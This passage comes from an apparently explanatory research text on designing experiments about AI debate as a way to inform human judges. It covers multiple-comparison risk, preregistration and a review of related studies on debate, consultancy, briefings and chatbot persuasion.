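With five groups there are ten possible pairs to compare. Even if all the methods had the same effect, there would be nearly a 30% chance that at least one pair differed significantly at the 5% level. Interpreting the results only after seeing them adds to the risk of a false conclusion, because a researcher can then explain any result in debate's favour. If debate verdicts match those from the briefing, the researcher can say that debate informed the judges, and if they differ, that debate exposed mistakes in the briefing.

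The remedy is to publish the prediction before collecting any verdicts. For the city charge, an experimenter might predict that debate will come within 5 points of a briefing on the facts the debaters cited, and that speaking order will move the vote by less than 5 points. The plan should also name the result that would count against debate, such as a 10-point gap between the original debate and its plain rewrite. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) shows that researchers can do this with political questions. It reports a preregistered experiment that divided 527 people among eight forms of dialogue with an AI system and some reference conditions, though it measured hostility between political groups and related attitudes, not the quality of verdicts.

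### Has anyone run all four conditions?

A search up to October 2026 found no experiment that compared debate, consultancy, a neutral briefing and unaided judgment on questions without an answer key. The closest is a 2025 study of moral dilemmas by Carro and colleagues, which had no neutral briefing or unaided verdicts. They suggest that future studies measure judges' prior beliefs and test whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs.

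Other experiments include different parts of the design. Xu and colleagues had two slanted summaries and a control group, but no balanced summary or debate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on the minimum wage, immigration and transgender rights that randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot trying to persuade them, watch a video of a person making a case, or watch an unrelated video. These conditions resemble consultancy and unaided judgment, but nobody argued the other side. Elasky and Nakasako tested seven formats, more than any other study here, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

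Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024) that comes close to comparing debate with a briefing. Shi and colleagues showed people either a debate among several AI-generated characters or a more traditional presentation of retrieved information. The debate didn't shift beliefs more overall, but it seemed to offer some protection to people strongly prone to confirmation bias. Retrieved information isn't a balanced summary, though, and the experiment had no consultancy condition.
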